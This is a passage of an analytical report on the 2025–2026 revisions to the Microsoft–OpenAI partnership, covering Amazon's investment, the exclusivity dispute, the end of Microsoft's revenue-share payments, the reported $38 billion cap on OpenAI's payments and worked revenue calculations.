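In October 2025, the companies announced no ceiling on OpenAI's payments, which The Information (2026) later reported could have totaled $135 billion through 2030. Microsoft's payments to OpenAI also continued. In their October posts, the companies mention only "the revenue share agreement", without distinguishing OpenAI's payments from Microsoft's, but Microsoft announced in April 2026 that it would "no longer" pay a share.

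Microsoft also kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the exclusive cloud for the API, with some new exceptions. OpenAI could sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, and could release some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. It could also develop products with other companies and offer them on any cloud if they were not API products.

Altman said that only "stateless APIs", which keep no memory of earlier requests, remained exclusive to Azure. OpenAI planned to distribute everything else more widely. Amazon and Google could now compete freely to rent computing power to OpenAI, but they still could not sell their own customers ordinary API access to OpenAI's leading models.

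## From the Amazon deal to the new terms, February–April 2026

Four months after the October agreement, OpenAI made a deal with Amazon that tested the limits of Azure's remaining exclusivity. By mid-March, Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit. On April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that removed the cause of the dispute.

### The Amazon deal

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, nearly four times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed since 2019. Amazon would start with $15 billion and add $35 billion later if certain conditions were met. The companies redacted those conditions from their securities filings, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, which relays GeekWire's reading of the documents. The $35 billion commitment would also end if OpenAI and Amazon terminated their collaboration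 agreement. Amazon later invested the full amount for a stake of about 5%, according to a July Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

As with Microsoft's early investments, some of the money would flow back. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract to rent computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and now added $100 billion over eight years. (The reported cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft is also $38 billion, but the two sums are unrelated.)

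Amazon's $50 billion investment should not have increased the revenue share OpenAI owed Microsoft, because an investment is not a sale. Sales of OpenAI products through Amazon could have increased it, and the deal included two such products. One was Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). AWS became its "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider". Under that wording, OpenAI could still sell Frontier itself, but no other cloud company could, including Microsoft.

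The other product was a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which the two companies would build together and offer on Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models. OpenAI's ordinary API is stateless, so a customer's software has to send the relevant background with every request. A stateful service keeps that background. An agent working on an insurance claim could return to it a week later and still have the documents, a record of the steps it had finished and its permission to use the insurer's database.

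This technical difference mattered because, as Altman had said, only stateless APIs remained exclusive to Azure. Jackson (2026) reports in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* that Amazon and OpenAI designed their product around this limit and had said so.

### Two readings of Azure's exclusivity

At first Microsoft welcomed the deal in public. In a joint statement on the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their agreements had "always contemplated" such collaborations and that nothing in their relationship had changed. But they also said that Azure would host any stateless API calls that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon, and that OpenAI's "first party products, including Frontier", would stay on Azure.

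The second limit is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement about Amazon, in which the company said it would use Amazon's Trainium chips to support demand for Frontier. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* describes an arrangement in which customers who bought Frontier from Amazon would use it through Bedrock, and customers who bought it from OpenAI would use it through Azure. That arrangement would fit both statements if "first party" meant only what OpenAI sold directly.

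The limit on stateless calls was harder to apply. An agent's memory can sit in one data center while the model runs in another. At each step, the agent's software sends the stored background to the model and gets an answer back, much like a stateless request. If the limit covered each of these exchanges, Amazon could store the agent's memory but would have to send every request to Azure. If it applied only to the finished product as a whole, Amazon could run the entire service. Neither company has published the clause, so outsiders cannot tell which reading was right.

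On March 18 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Tanna (2026), in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, summarized the story for Reuters, which could not immediately verify it. Microsoft executives reportedly thought the plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, "if not the letter". An unnamed source on Microsoft's side said of a possible breach, "We will sue them." The companies were trying to settle the matter before Frontier's launch.

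Microsoft was milder on the record. A spokesperson repeated the February sentence about stateless APIs and said the company was confident that OpenAI respected "this legal obligation", according to a later version of the Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately comment.

The threat to sue came from an unnamed person during negotiations, when Microsoft had reason to sound determined. A complaint about the spirit of a contract is also a weak basis for a lawsuit. BTW Media found no public court filing, and Foley (2026) wrote in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action.

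Both sides had reasons to settle. If a court had blocked the products and Amazon had ended the collaboration, OpenAI could have lost the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's investment. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so a lawsuit that drove Amazon away would have reduced the value of its own stake.

The revenue share also gave Microsoft some protection, since the joint statement confirmed that the share covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. At the reported 20% rates, if a customer spent $100 on OpenAI's services through AWS, Microsoft would receive about $20 without having to run the servers. But if the customer would otherwise have spent that $100 on the Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft would have kept about $80 before costs. The Amazon deal therefore threatened Microsoft mainly by drawing customers away from Azure.

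### Other pressures on the agreement

OpenAI had wanted to sell more widely for some time. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, told staff in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership had limited the company's reach among large businesses, according to CNBC reporting cited by Quartz. Many such businesses already keep their data and software on AWS or Google Cloud, and adding a second cloud provider just to use one company's models is inconvenient. OpenAI's rival Anthropic did not have this problem because it was the only major AI developer whose models were available on all three big clouds, according to *An amicable split between OpenAI and Microsoft*.

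OpenAI was also preparing to go public, possibly before the end of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that many thought the new deal would help, because it made OpenAI look less dependent on one partner and clarified what it owed.

Microsoft also had reasons to loosen its ties to OpenAI. It was short of computing capacity for AI, which limited the growth of its cloud business. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion (calculated), which worried some investors because OpenAI was not profitable. Microsoft had also begun to use Anthropic's models in its own products.

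The announcement came on the day jury selection began in Musk's lawsuit against both companies. GeekWire called the timing notable because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was a main issue in the case. Neither company mentioned the trial, and the Amazon dispute is enough to explain why they needed a deal that spring.

### The announcement, clause by clause

Microsoft and OpenAI set out the new terms in five short points. The first settled the dispute by allowing OpenAI to serve "all its products to customers across any cloud provider", so it no longer mattered whether an Amazon product was stateless or stateful, or whether it counted as an API. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote the same day that OpenAI's models would be available directly on AWS "in the coming weeks", according to Reuters' *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity to free up path for Amazon, Google* (2026).

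Foley suggested that in the deal Microsoft mostly approved what was already happening. That is true of computing power, which OpenAI was already renting from Amazon and Google, but not of ordinary API access to OpenAI's leading models, which neither company could sell to its customers before April 27.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. Read literally, this lets OpenAI go elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to help. GeekWire and PPC Land both paraphrased the condition with "or", which would give OpenAI much more freedom. For example, if a new product needed a chip that Azure lacks and Microsoft offered to install it within six months, OpenAI might have to wait under the "and" wording but could launch on AWS immediately under the "or"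 wording.

The companies did not say how long a product must stay on Azure before it can appear elsewhere, so a lead of one day might be enough. They also did not say whether Amazon is still the only outside cloud company that may distribute Frontier. Their agreement lets OpenAI use any cloud but does not require it to use all of them, so Amazon's exclusive right could well still apply.

The companies also said that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, the same end date as in October, but that the licence would now be non-exclusive. OpenAI can therefore grant similar rights to others, which it would need to do before Amazon or Google could sell its models from their own data centers. Some reports, including Reuters' summary and Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), also gave 2032 as the end of Azure's role as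 primary cloud, but the companies attached that date only to the licence.

The third point reads in full, "Microsoft will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI." The companies gave no reason and no separate starting date. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying the share.

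Bloomberg's reading makes commercial sense, because a company will normally pay more to be the only outside seller of a product than to be one of several. But losing exclusivity would usually only reduce a seller's payments, and Microsoft's fell to zero. In the same package, Microsoft accepted a cap on what it would receive from OpenAI, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments by reaching AGI. The end of Microsoft's payments may therefore have compensated it for the cap as well as for the lost exclusivity. As PPC Land pointed out, neither company has explained the decision.

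Under the fourth point, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and under a total cap. Nadella had already given Microsoft investors the 2030 date in October, but under the new terms OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by showing that it has built AGI. Ars Technica called the phrase about technology progress an apparent reference to the old AGI condition. A New York Times story, republished by the Miami Herald as *Microsoft and OpenAI loosen their partnership*, reported that the new agreement removes the language that could have stopped the payments.

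The payments could still end before 2030. The cap applies to their total across all years, so if OpenAI sells enough to reach it in 2029, for example, it owes nothing more. An early end therefore depends on the total paid, rather than on a decision by a panel of experts as under the October terms.

The companies did not say whether the panel still exists. It could still have a purpose, because in October they had also made Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods depend on the panel's verdict, and they did not mention that access in April.

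In the last point they said only that Microsoft continues to share in OpenAI's growth "as a major shareholder", and gave no new figure for its stake.

### Old and new terms

The companies described the April agreement as an amendment to their existing one, so any October term they did not mention may still apply.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of OpenAI's payments | When the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 according to Nadella | Through 2030, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI |
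| Rate of OpenAI's payments | Not disclosed; reported as 20% | "Same percentage" |
| Cap on OpenAI's payments | None announced | Total cap, amount not disclosed |
| Timing of OpenAI's payments | Over "a longer period of time" | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's payments | Continued | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
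| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's API | Only on Azure, except for US national security customers | Any cloud |
| OpenAI's other products | Any cloud | Any cloud |
| Azure's priority | Exclusive host of the API | Primary cloud; products ship there first |
| OpenAI's Azure commitment | Another $250 billion | Not mentioned |
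| Microsoft's stake | About 27% | "Major shareholder", no figure |

### What the companies left out

The announcement is too short for anyone to work out how much OpenAI will pay. The companies did not disclose:

- the percentage
- the amount of the total cap
- whether payments made before April 27 count towards the cap
- which of OpenAI's revenue the percentage applies to
- whether that revenue includes sales through Amazon or Google

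The missing percentage matters least, since Axios and Ars Technica both gave it as 20%, in line with earlier reports.

It is less clear from what date payments count towards the cap. If all of OpenAI's past payments count, OpenAI had already used up part of the cap by April. Its payments for 2024 and 2025 probably totalled between $1.8 billion and $3.3 billion (calculated from the leaked figures, using the reported 20% rate for the upper end). OpenAI could also postpone some of what it owed for 2025. If it pays that money in 2027, the amount might count towards the cap as a new payment or be excluded as an old debt.

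News reports differ on which revenue OpenAI must share. Axios wrote that OpenAI pays 20% of "its revenue", without exceptions. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, described the payment as a share of OpenAI's product sales, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. The New York Times story said OpenAI pays when Microsoft provides OpenAI's technology to customers through Microsoft's cloud. If that were right, OpenAI might owe nothing on a ChatGPT subscription that ran on another company's servers.

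The New York Times version is the least likely of the three. It conflicts with what the companies said in February about partnerships with other cloud providers. It also resembles the payments Microsoft used to make on its Azure sales, so the newspaper may have confused the two kinds of payment.

Even the broader descriptions of the revenue share leave unclear whether it covers advertising in ChatGPT. Earlier reports mention only ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and PPC Land reports that by April they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. If the share covers ads, OpenAI would owe Microsoft about $20 million a year on that revenue (calculated), and more if it grows.

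Sales through Amazon most likely count toward the revenue share. They did under the old terms, and the companies did not announce a change. Microsoft would have been unwise to exempt them, because OpenAI could then save about $20 on every $100 sale by sending the customer to AWS. The same reasoning applies to sales through Google, although OpenAI had not announced a deal to sell its models there when the new terms came out.

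But the companies have not said how they would measure such a sale. In a hypothetical sale, a customer pays Amazon $100 to use an OpenAI model, and Amazon keeps $30 and passes on $70. A 20% share would be $20 if based on the full price, or $14 if based on what OpenAI receives. This difference matters more as OpenAI sells more through other clouds.

### How investors reacted

Microsoft's shares moved little after the announcement, though reports differ on the size of the move. Reuters' *Microsoft Reaches End of Exclusive Access to OpenAI Technology* (2026) reported a fall of nearly 3%. In a longer story later that day, Reuters gave the initial fall as 1.3% and had the shares up 0.3% by midday. Quartz reported that they were down about 1% on the day. Microsoft's shares had risen as much as 4.2% in October, when the companies announced their previous agreement.

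Alphabet, Google's parent company, was up 2.3% at midday, while Amazon was down 0.73%. Amazon had more to gain immediately, but investors had known about its OpenAI partnership since February. Its fall of less than 1% could also have been unrelated to the news.

Analysts were mostly positive. Barclays called the deal good for both companies and argued that Microsoft could put the capital it would have needed for OpenAI's data centers into its own products. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Reuters that the deal was "essential" for OpenAI to succeed with large businesses. David Berry, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, thought Microsoft would benefit because it could now choose the best models from several developers, while OpenAI would have to keep its models good enough to attract cloud providers. His colleague Wes Miller told Foley that the looser terms should also ease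 regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

Microsoft's share price changed little, but investors may still have thought the deal important. They had to weigh the loss of exclusive sales against the end of Microsoft's payments, and compare a guarantee against AGI with a cap of unknown size. They could not yet value the second trade-off. Two weeks later, The Information reported a cap of $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) relayed the report on May 11.

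## The end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI

Microsoft's payments were by far the smaller of the two revenue shares. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show $303 million from Microsoft, while OpenAI probably owed Microsoft up to $2.6 billion. But ending Microsoft's payments gave each company a stronger reason to win customers from the other.

### The $100 sale under the new terms

When a business spends $100 on OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft now keeps the whole $100, including the roughly $20 it used to pass on to OpenAI. When OpenAI makes a $100 sale directly, it still pays Microsoft about $20, until its total payments reach the cap.

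| $100 sale, before costs (calculated at the reported 20% rates) | Before April 27, 2026 | Now | Once OpenAI reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by OpenAI: OpenAI keeps | $80 | $80 | $100 |
| Sold by OpenAI: Microsoft receives | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Sold by Microsoft: OpenAI receives | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Sold by Microsoft: Microsoft keeps | $80 | $100 | $100 |

To include computing costs, suppose that Azure charges OpenAI $40 to serve a direct customer and that running the servers costs Microsoft $30 (both figures are invented). Under the old terms, OpenAI made $40 if it sold to the customer itself and $20 if Microsoft made the sale, so OpenAI gained an extra $20 by making the sale itself. Now OpenAI makes nothing on Microsoft's sale, so the extra gain is $40.

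The value to Microsoft of keeping the customer also doubled, from $20 to $40. Microsoft used to make $50 on its own sale and $30 on OpenAI's, from the revenue share and its profit on the servers. It now makes $70 on its own sale and still makes $30 on OpenAI's. After allowing for its stake of about 27% in OpenAI, Microsoft gains about $14.60 before tax from each $20 it no longer pays (calculated).

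The old terms sometimes gave OpenAI a reason to leave a sale to Microsoft. If computing costs exceeded $60 per $100 of sales, OpenAI made more from its $20 share of Microsoft's sale than from selling directly. Now OpenAI does better by selling directly whenever those costs are below $80.

### Competing for the same customers

Businesses were already buying more access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI than from Microsoft before the terms changed, The Information reported. *Microsoft’s OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* (Nayar, 2026) gives the report's 2025 figures as nearly $2 billion for OpenAI's direct sales and $1.5 billion for Microsoft's sales through Azure.

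The $2 billion probably covers only API access to the models. The Information had separately reported that about 40% of OpenAI's revenue came from business customers, which implies $5.2 billion for 2025, but that includes ChatGPT subscriptions for employees. The Information based its estimates on company filings, private OpenAI documents and people familiar with the business. Microsoft declined to comment, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Generates $30 Billion From OpenAI-Related Business, More Than Doubling Investment* (2026).

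OpenAI can also sell through other clouds. Two weeks before the new terms, its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that demand through Amazon was "frankly staggering" and that OpenAI was working hard to make Amazon a large sales channel (Axios, *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*, 2026). Dresser had an interest in encouraging the sales staff, and the quoted passages contain no sales figures.

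OpenAI's gain from a sale through Amazon depends on how much Amazon keeps. Suppose Amazon passed on only $20 of each $100, as Microsoft used to do. OpenAI would keep $16 if Microsoft's share is based on what OpenAI receives, but nothing if it is based on the full price.

Microsoft now has more room to compete on price. It could cut the price of a $100 service to $80 and still keep as much, before costs, as it did at the full price under the old terms. If OpenAI matched that price on a direct sale, it would keep $64 after paying Microsoft's share. This advantage will last until OpenAI reaches the cap.

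Microsoft also has a new reason to steer customers towards OpenAI's models. It sells models from several developers on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and the number of customers using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic pays Microsoft a share of the sales of its Claude models, but Microsoft keeps everything customers pay for OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI might therefore gain users on Azure without earning anything from them.

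### How the companies book these payments

When one company sells another's product, each has to decide how much of the price to count as revenue. A company that books sales gross counts the full price and records its partner's cut as an expense. A company that books sales net counts only the part it keeps. (This is separate from whether a total for the two revenue shares is gross or net of payments in the other direction.)

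Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on which company is the "principal", the one that controls the service being sold. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said it matters who controls the customer relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. She added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

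OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal for the Azure OpenAI service, according to a report by The Information quoted in Parekh's *AI*. Microsoft ran the service and had exclusive rights to use OpenAI's IP. OpenAI therefore booked only its $20 share of a $100 sale on Azure, but booked the full $100 when it made the sale itself, before deducting its payment to Microsoft.

Microsoft would have booked the full $100 of an Azure sale as revenue and the $20 it paid OpenAI as a cost, probably under cost of revenue, where it includes royalties. Microsoft also counts OpenAI's payments to it as revenue, so $100 of customer spending used to produce $120 of reported revenue at the two companies combined, whichever one made the sale. A $100 sale on Azure now produces $100 of reported revenue, all of it at Microsoft.

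Ending the payments therefore lowers Microsoft's costs without changing its revenue. Nearly all the revenue OpenAI loses was profit, because OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind sales on Azure. The $303 million was 2.3% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 (calculated). According to Sacra's *OpenAI*, the company's annualized revenue figures exclude licensing income from Microsoft, so the change may not affect the sales figures that OpenAI publicizes most.

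When a customer moves $100 of spending from Azure to OpenAI, OpenAI's reported revenue from that customer now rises from zero to $100, where previously it rose from $20 to $100. OpenAI can therefore report growth even if its customers are spending no more in total than before.

The Information wrote in March 2026 that it was not yet clear how OpenAI would book sales through Amazon. If Amazon kept $30 of a $100 sale, OpenAI would report $100 in revenue with gross booking and $70 with net booking, though it would keep $70 either way. One of OpenAI's reasons for booking Azure sales net does not apply to Amazon, which has no exclusive licence to OpenAI's models.

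The difference also complicates comparisons with Anthropic, which reports gross revenue from sales through cloud companies. In September 2026, Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to exceed $65 billion during the year, compared with more than $40 billion for OpenAI. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking these sales net would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 6% to 10%, which would explain only a small part of the gap.

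### How much income OpenAI gave up

The $303 million in OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 is the best starting point for an estimate. The Information reported that Microsoft earned $1.5 billion from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The $303 million is almost exactly 20% of that, which suggests that it was a revenue share. However, The Information had seen OpenAI's private financial documents and may have calculated Microsoft's sales from the payment, which makes the match weaker evidence.

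If the $1.5 billion is right, Microsoft owed OpenAI little more than the $303 million for 2025, unless Bing added a large amount. Netting is then less likely to explain the whole gap in OpenAI's payments that year.

Microsoft's payments to OpenAI would probably have grown if they had continued. Azure's revenue rose 40% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and the annualized revenue of Microsoft's AI business rose 123%, according to Microsoft's earnings call (2026). The AI figure may overstate the growth in sales of OpenAI's models, since it could include OpenAI's rental of Azure servers.

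The table shows what OpenAI would have received from April 27, 2026 to the end of 2030 if Microsoft had kept paying until then. Neither company has published an end date for those payments. The amounts are calculated and are not discounted for later payment.

| Assumption | Payment for all of 2026 | Total lost through 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth after 2025 | $303 million | $1.4 billion |
| 40% growth every year | $424 million | $4.5 billion |
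| 123% growth in 2026, then 40% a year | $676 million | $7.2 billion |

OpenAI most likely gave up between $4 billion and $7 billion. The lowest total is unlikely because demand for AI services on Azure was still growing quickly. Growth of 123% every year is also unlikely, because Microsoft would be selling about $84 billion of OpenAI's models in 2030.

*Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a much larger loss. It cites a person familiar with the numbers who said that gross booking would add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue. If OpenAI was receiving 20% of its partners' sales and the other 80% came to $8 billion, the partners were selling $10 billion a year and paying OpenAI $2 billion. Without further growth, losing those payments from April 27 would cost OpenAI about $9.4 billion by the end of 2030.

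That is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Almost all such sales went through Microsoft at the time and would have had to grow to nearly seven times their 2025 level by April 2026. The source gave $8 billion as a maximum, and Albergotti notes that OpenAI's percentage varies between partnerships. The audited figure is the better basis for an estimate, but the $8 billion is a reason not to treat $7 billion as a firm ceiling.

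OpenAI's loss could also be slightly smaller than these totals. If it owed Microsoft 20% of all its revenue, including what Microsoft paid it, it returned $4 of every $20 it received from Microsoft, so its loss on each $100 Azure sale would be $16. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI owed a share of the money it received from Microsoft.

### What Microsoft told investors

Two days after the announcement, an analyst asked on Microsoft's earnings call whether the new agreement would change the company's finances. Nadella answered that Microsoft had a leading AI model "royalty free" until 2032, with full IP rights, and added, "we fully plan to exploit it". Amy Hood, the finance chief, linked this directly to the end of Microsoft's payments. She also called the predictability of OpenAI's payments through 2030 "a real positive for us".

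Earlier in the call, Hood had explained how free access to OpenAI's technology could help Microsoft's margins. Microsoft can use the IP in its own products without paying for each sale, so it keeps more of the price. In the example above, its profit on a $100 Azure sale rises from $50 to $70. However, Microsoft still pays for the servers, and it originally obtained these rights through a partnership to which it committed $13 billion.

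The savings are small for a company of Microsoft's size. Its cost of revenue was $106.4 billion in the year to June 30, 2026, and payments of $303 million to $676 million would be 0.3% to 0.6% of that (calculated). Hood told investors to expect the gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business to fall from 66% to about 64% in the next quarter, because of spending on AI and heavier use of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The savings are too small to prevent the expected fall.

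Microsoft also takes in far more from OpenAI than it saves by ending the payments. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to September 30, 2026. At that rate, Microsoft takes in more from OpenAI in a week than it would have paid OpenAI in all of 2026 under any of the three growth assumptions.

### What exclusivity was worth

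Ending the payments saves Microsoft money on every sale, but in the same deal Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. The Information wrote at the time that both concessions could be significant and that it was hard to tell which side had given up more. Analysts at Wedbush Securities later judged the revised agreement good for Microsoft overall, partly because Microsoft no longer shares its Azure revenue, according to Placera's *Microsoft's Revised OpenAI Deal Strengthens AI Strategy, Wedbush Securities Says*.

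OpenAI could replace the lost income with a small increase in sales. Its leaked accounts show that it kept about 43% of its 2025 revenue after the direct costs of providing its products. At that margin, it would need $1 billion to $1.6 billion in extra sales to replace the $424 million to $676 million that Microsoft might have paid for all of 2026. That is about two to three weeks of sales, based on second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. It would need more if Amazon or Google took a large cut of those sales.

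Microsoft can likewise lose some customers without its profit falling. In the example above, it could lose about 29% of its sales of OpenAI's models to Amazon before its total profit on them fell below the old level. It could lose 40% if it also received an extra $20 in revenue share on each $100 that moved to Amazon. But if OpenAI is going to reach the total cap anyway, Microsoft would only receive the revenue share sooner, and the total would not increase.

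For now, a lost customer costs Microsoft less than these calculations suggest. Hood expected computing capacity to remain short through at least the end of 2026, so Microsoft can give a departing customer's servers to another customer. Some of Amazon's sales will also go to businesses that would never have moved to Azure for OpenAI's models, and Microsoft loses nothing on those.

Exclusivity may have been worth more to Microsoft for the other products it helped sell. By April 2026, more than 15,000 customers were using both Foundry and Fabric, Microsoft's data-analysis service, up 60% in a year. Nadella said large customers were buying more of Microsoft's other cloud services as their use of AI grew. If such a customer moves its AI work to Amazon, it may move its databases there too, and Microsoft could lose much more than the $20 it now saves on each $100 sale.

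OpenAI probably got the better deal, since it gave up a small and uncertain income for access to customers on every major cloud. Microsoft's loss depends on how many customers leave Azure altogether. Its direct sales of OpenAI's models were only $1.5 billion in 2025, after almost three years of exclusivity, so the exclusive right it gave up had brought in little revenue directly.

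## The reported $38 billion cap on OpenAI's payments

The end of Microsoft's payments probably costs OpenAI between $4 billion and $7 billion through 2030 (calculated). The cap on OpenAI's total payments could save it many times that amount or nothing, depending on its sales over the same period.

In its May 11 report of a $38 billion cap, The Information wrote that a 20% share could otherwise have cost OpenAI as much as $135 billion through 2030 if the company met its long-term revenue goals. The difference is the $97 billion that the headline said OpenAI would save. (Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was also valued at about $135 billion in October 2025, but the two figures are unrelated.)

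The $38 billion figure comes from that report's single unnamed source. Palyekar, who covered the story for Reuters that day, could not immediately verify it, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Later articles add no independent confirmation. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* credits The Information. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note for the financial data company PitchBook, cites OpenAI's April announcement, which contains no dollar figure.

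The report is still credible. Both companies have confirmed that a cap exists, and The Information published the 20% rate eighteen months before a source confirmed it to CNBC. But an error of a few billion dollars would be hard for outsiders to detect.

### From payments to sales

At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap once its sales totaled $190 billion. Payments of $135 billion would require sales of $675 billion. OpenAI's leaked accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025. At that level, it would take more than fourteen years to reach the cap and almost fifty-two to reach the $675 billion in the revenue goals.

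The calculations below count only payments on sales made on or after January 1, 2026. If the cap also covers payments on sales from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI could reach it after another $173 billion of sales instead of $190 billion, based on the audited revenue that Zitron published for those years.

### Two paths to 2030

The table shows two hypothetical revenue paths. The fast path adds up to the $675 billion implied by OpenAI's goals. On the slow path, revenue grows by $5 billion a year. Payments on both paths are 20% of revenue, the reported rate.

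| Billions of dollars | Fast path: sales | Owed without a cap | Owed with the cap | Slow path: sales | Owed with or without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 5 |
| 2027 | 70 | 14 | 14 | 30 | 6 |
| 2028 | 120 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 7 |
| 2029 | 190 | 38 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| 2030 | 260 | 52 | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| **Total** | **675** | **135** | **38** | **175** | **35** |

On the fast path, OpenAI owes $21 billion for 2026 and 2027 together. It reaches the cap in September 2028 if that year's sales are spread evenly, and owes nothing on later sales. On the slow path, it owes $35 billion by the end of 2030, $3 billion below the cap, so the cap doesn't reduce its payments.

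On the fast path, OpenAI saves nothing in 2026 or 2027 and only $7 billion in 2028. The other $90 billion in savings comes in 2029 and 2030, the years for which its sales are hardest to forecast.

OpenAI could reach the cap later than these dates if the companies count payments toward it only when OpenAI makes them. The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI postpone some payments, and OpenAI reportedly expected to pay a little over $13 billion in 2026 and 2027, compared with $21 billion on the fast path. Postponing payments would not change the $38 billion total.

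### Where sales stood in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue in 2026 has been close to the fast path so far. It was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Rolfes, and a reported $6.7 billion in the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives the $10 billion figure, citing a person familiar with the matter. The total for the nine months is $22.4 billion, so the slow path's $25 billion for the whole year is almost certainly too low.

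At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its internal projections. At an annual rate of $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, bringing the 2026 total to roughly $35 billion.

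If OpenAI then sold $50 billion a year, with no growth, it would reach the cap in February 2030. Without a cap it would owe $47 billion through 2030, so the cap would save it about $9 billion. To stay below the cap, it would have to average less than $39 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, or 22% below its current pace. OpenAI will therefore probably reach the cap before 2031, unless much of its revenue turns out to be exempt from the revenue share.

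But to save $97 billion, OpenAI needs far more sales than it takes to reach the cap. On the fast path, its sales double to $70 billion in 2027, 40% above the pace at the end of November, and then nearly quadruple by 2030.

### What the AGI condition was worth

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's payments could have ended if the expert panel found that AGI had been reached. In April, Microsoft accepted the cap, but such a finding can no longer end the payments.

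One way to compare the two deals is by the expected value of their payments, which is the sum of each year's payment multiplied by the chance that Microsoft would have received it. If there were a 30% chance at the start of each year that a verdict would end the payments from that year on, Microsoft would have a 70% chance of collecting for 2026, 49% for 2027 and 17% for 2030.

On the fast path, the expected payments would be $4.9 billion for 2026, $6.9 billion for 2027, $8.2 billion for 2028, $9.1 billion for 2029 and $8.7 billion for 2030. They total about $38 billion, the same as the reported cap. This match depends on the invented revenue path and is not evidence that the companies set the cap this way.

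The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and includes the case in which OpenAI's sales stay at $50 billion a year from 2027.

| Chance of an AGI verdict each year | Old payments, fast path | Old payments, flat $50 billion a year | Old payments, slow path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $135 billion | $47 billion | $35 billion |
| 10% | $91 billion | $34 billion | $25 billion |
| 20% | $59 billion | $24 billion | $18 billion |
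| 30% | $38 billion | $17 billion | $12 billion |
| 40% | $23 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| **New payments, whatever the chance** | **$38 billion** | **$38 billion** | **$35 billion** |

On the fast path, Microsoft breaks even on the new terms if the yearly chance of an AGI verdict was 30%, and loses if it was lower. A 30% chance every year amounts to an 83% chance by 2030, so Microsoft would have had to think AGI very likely for the exchange to look fair.

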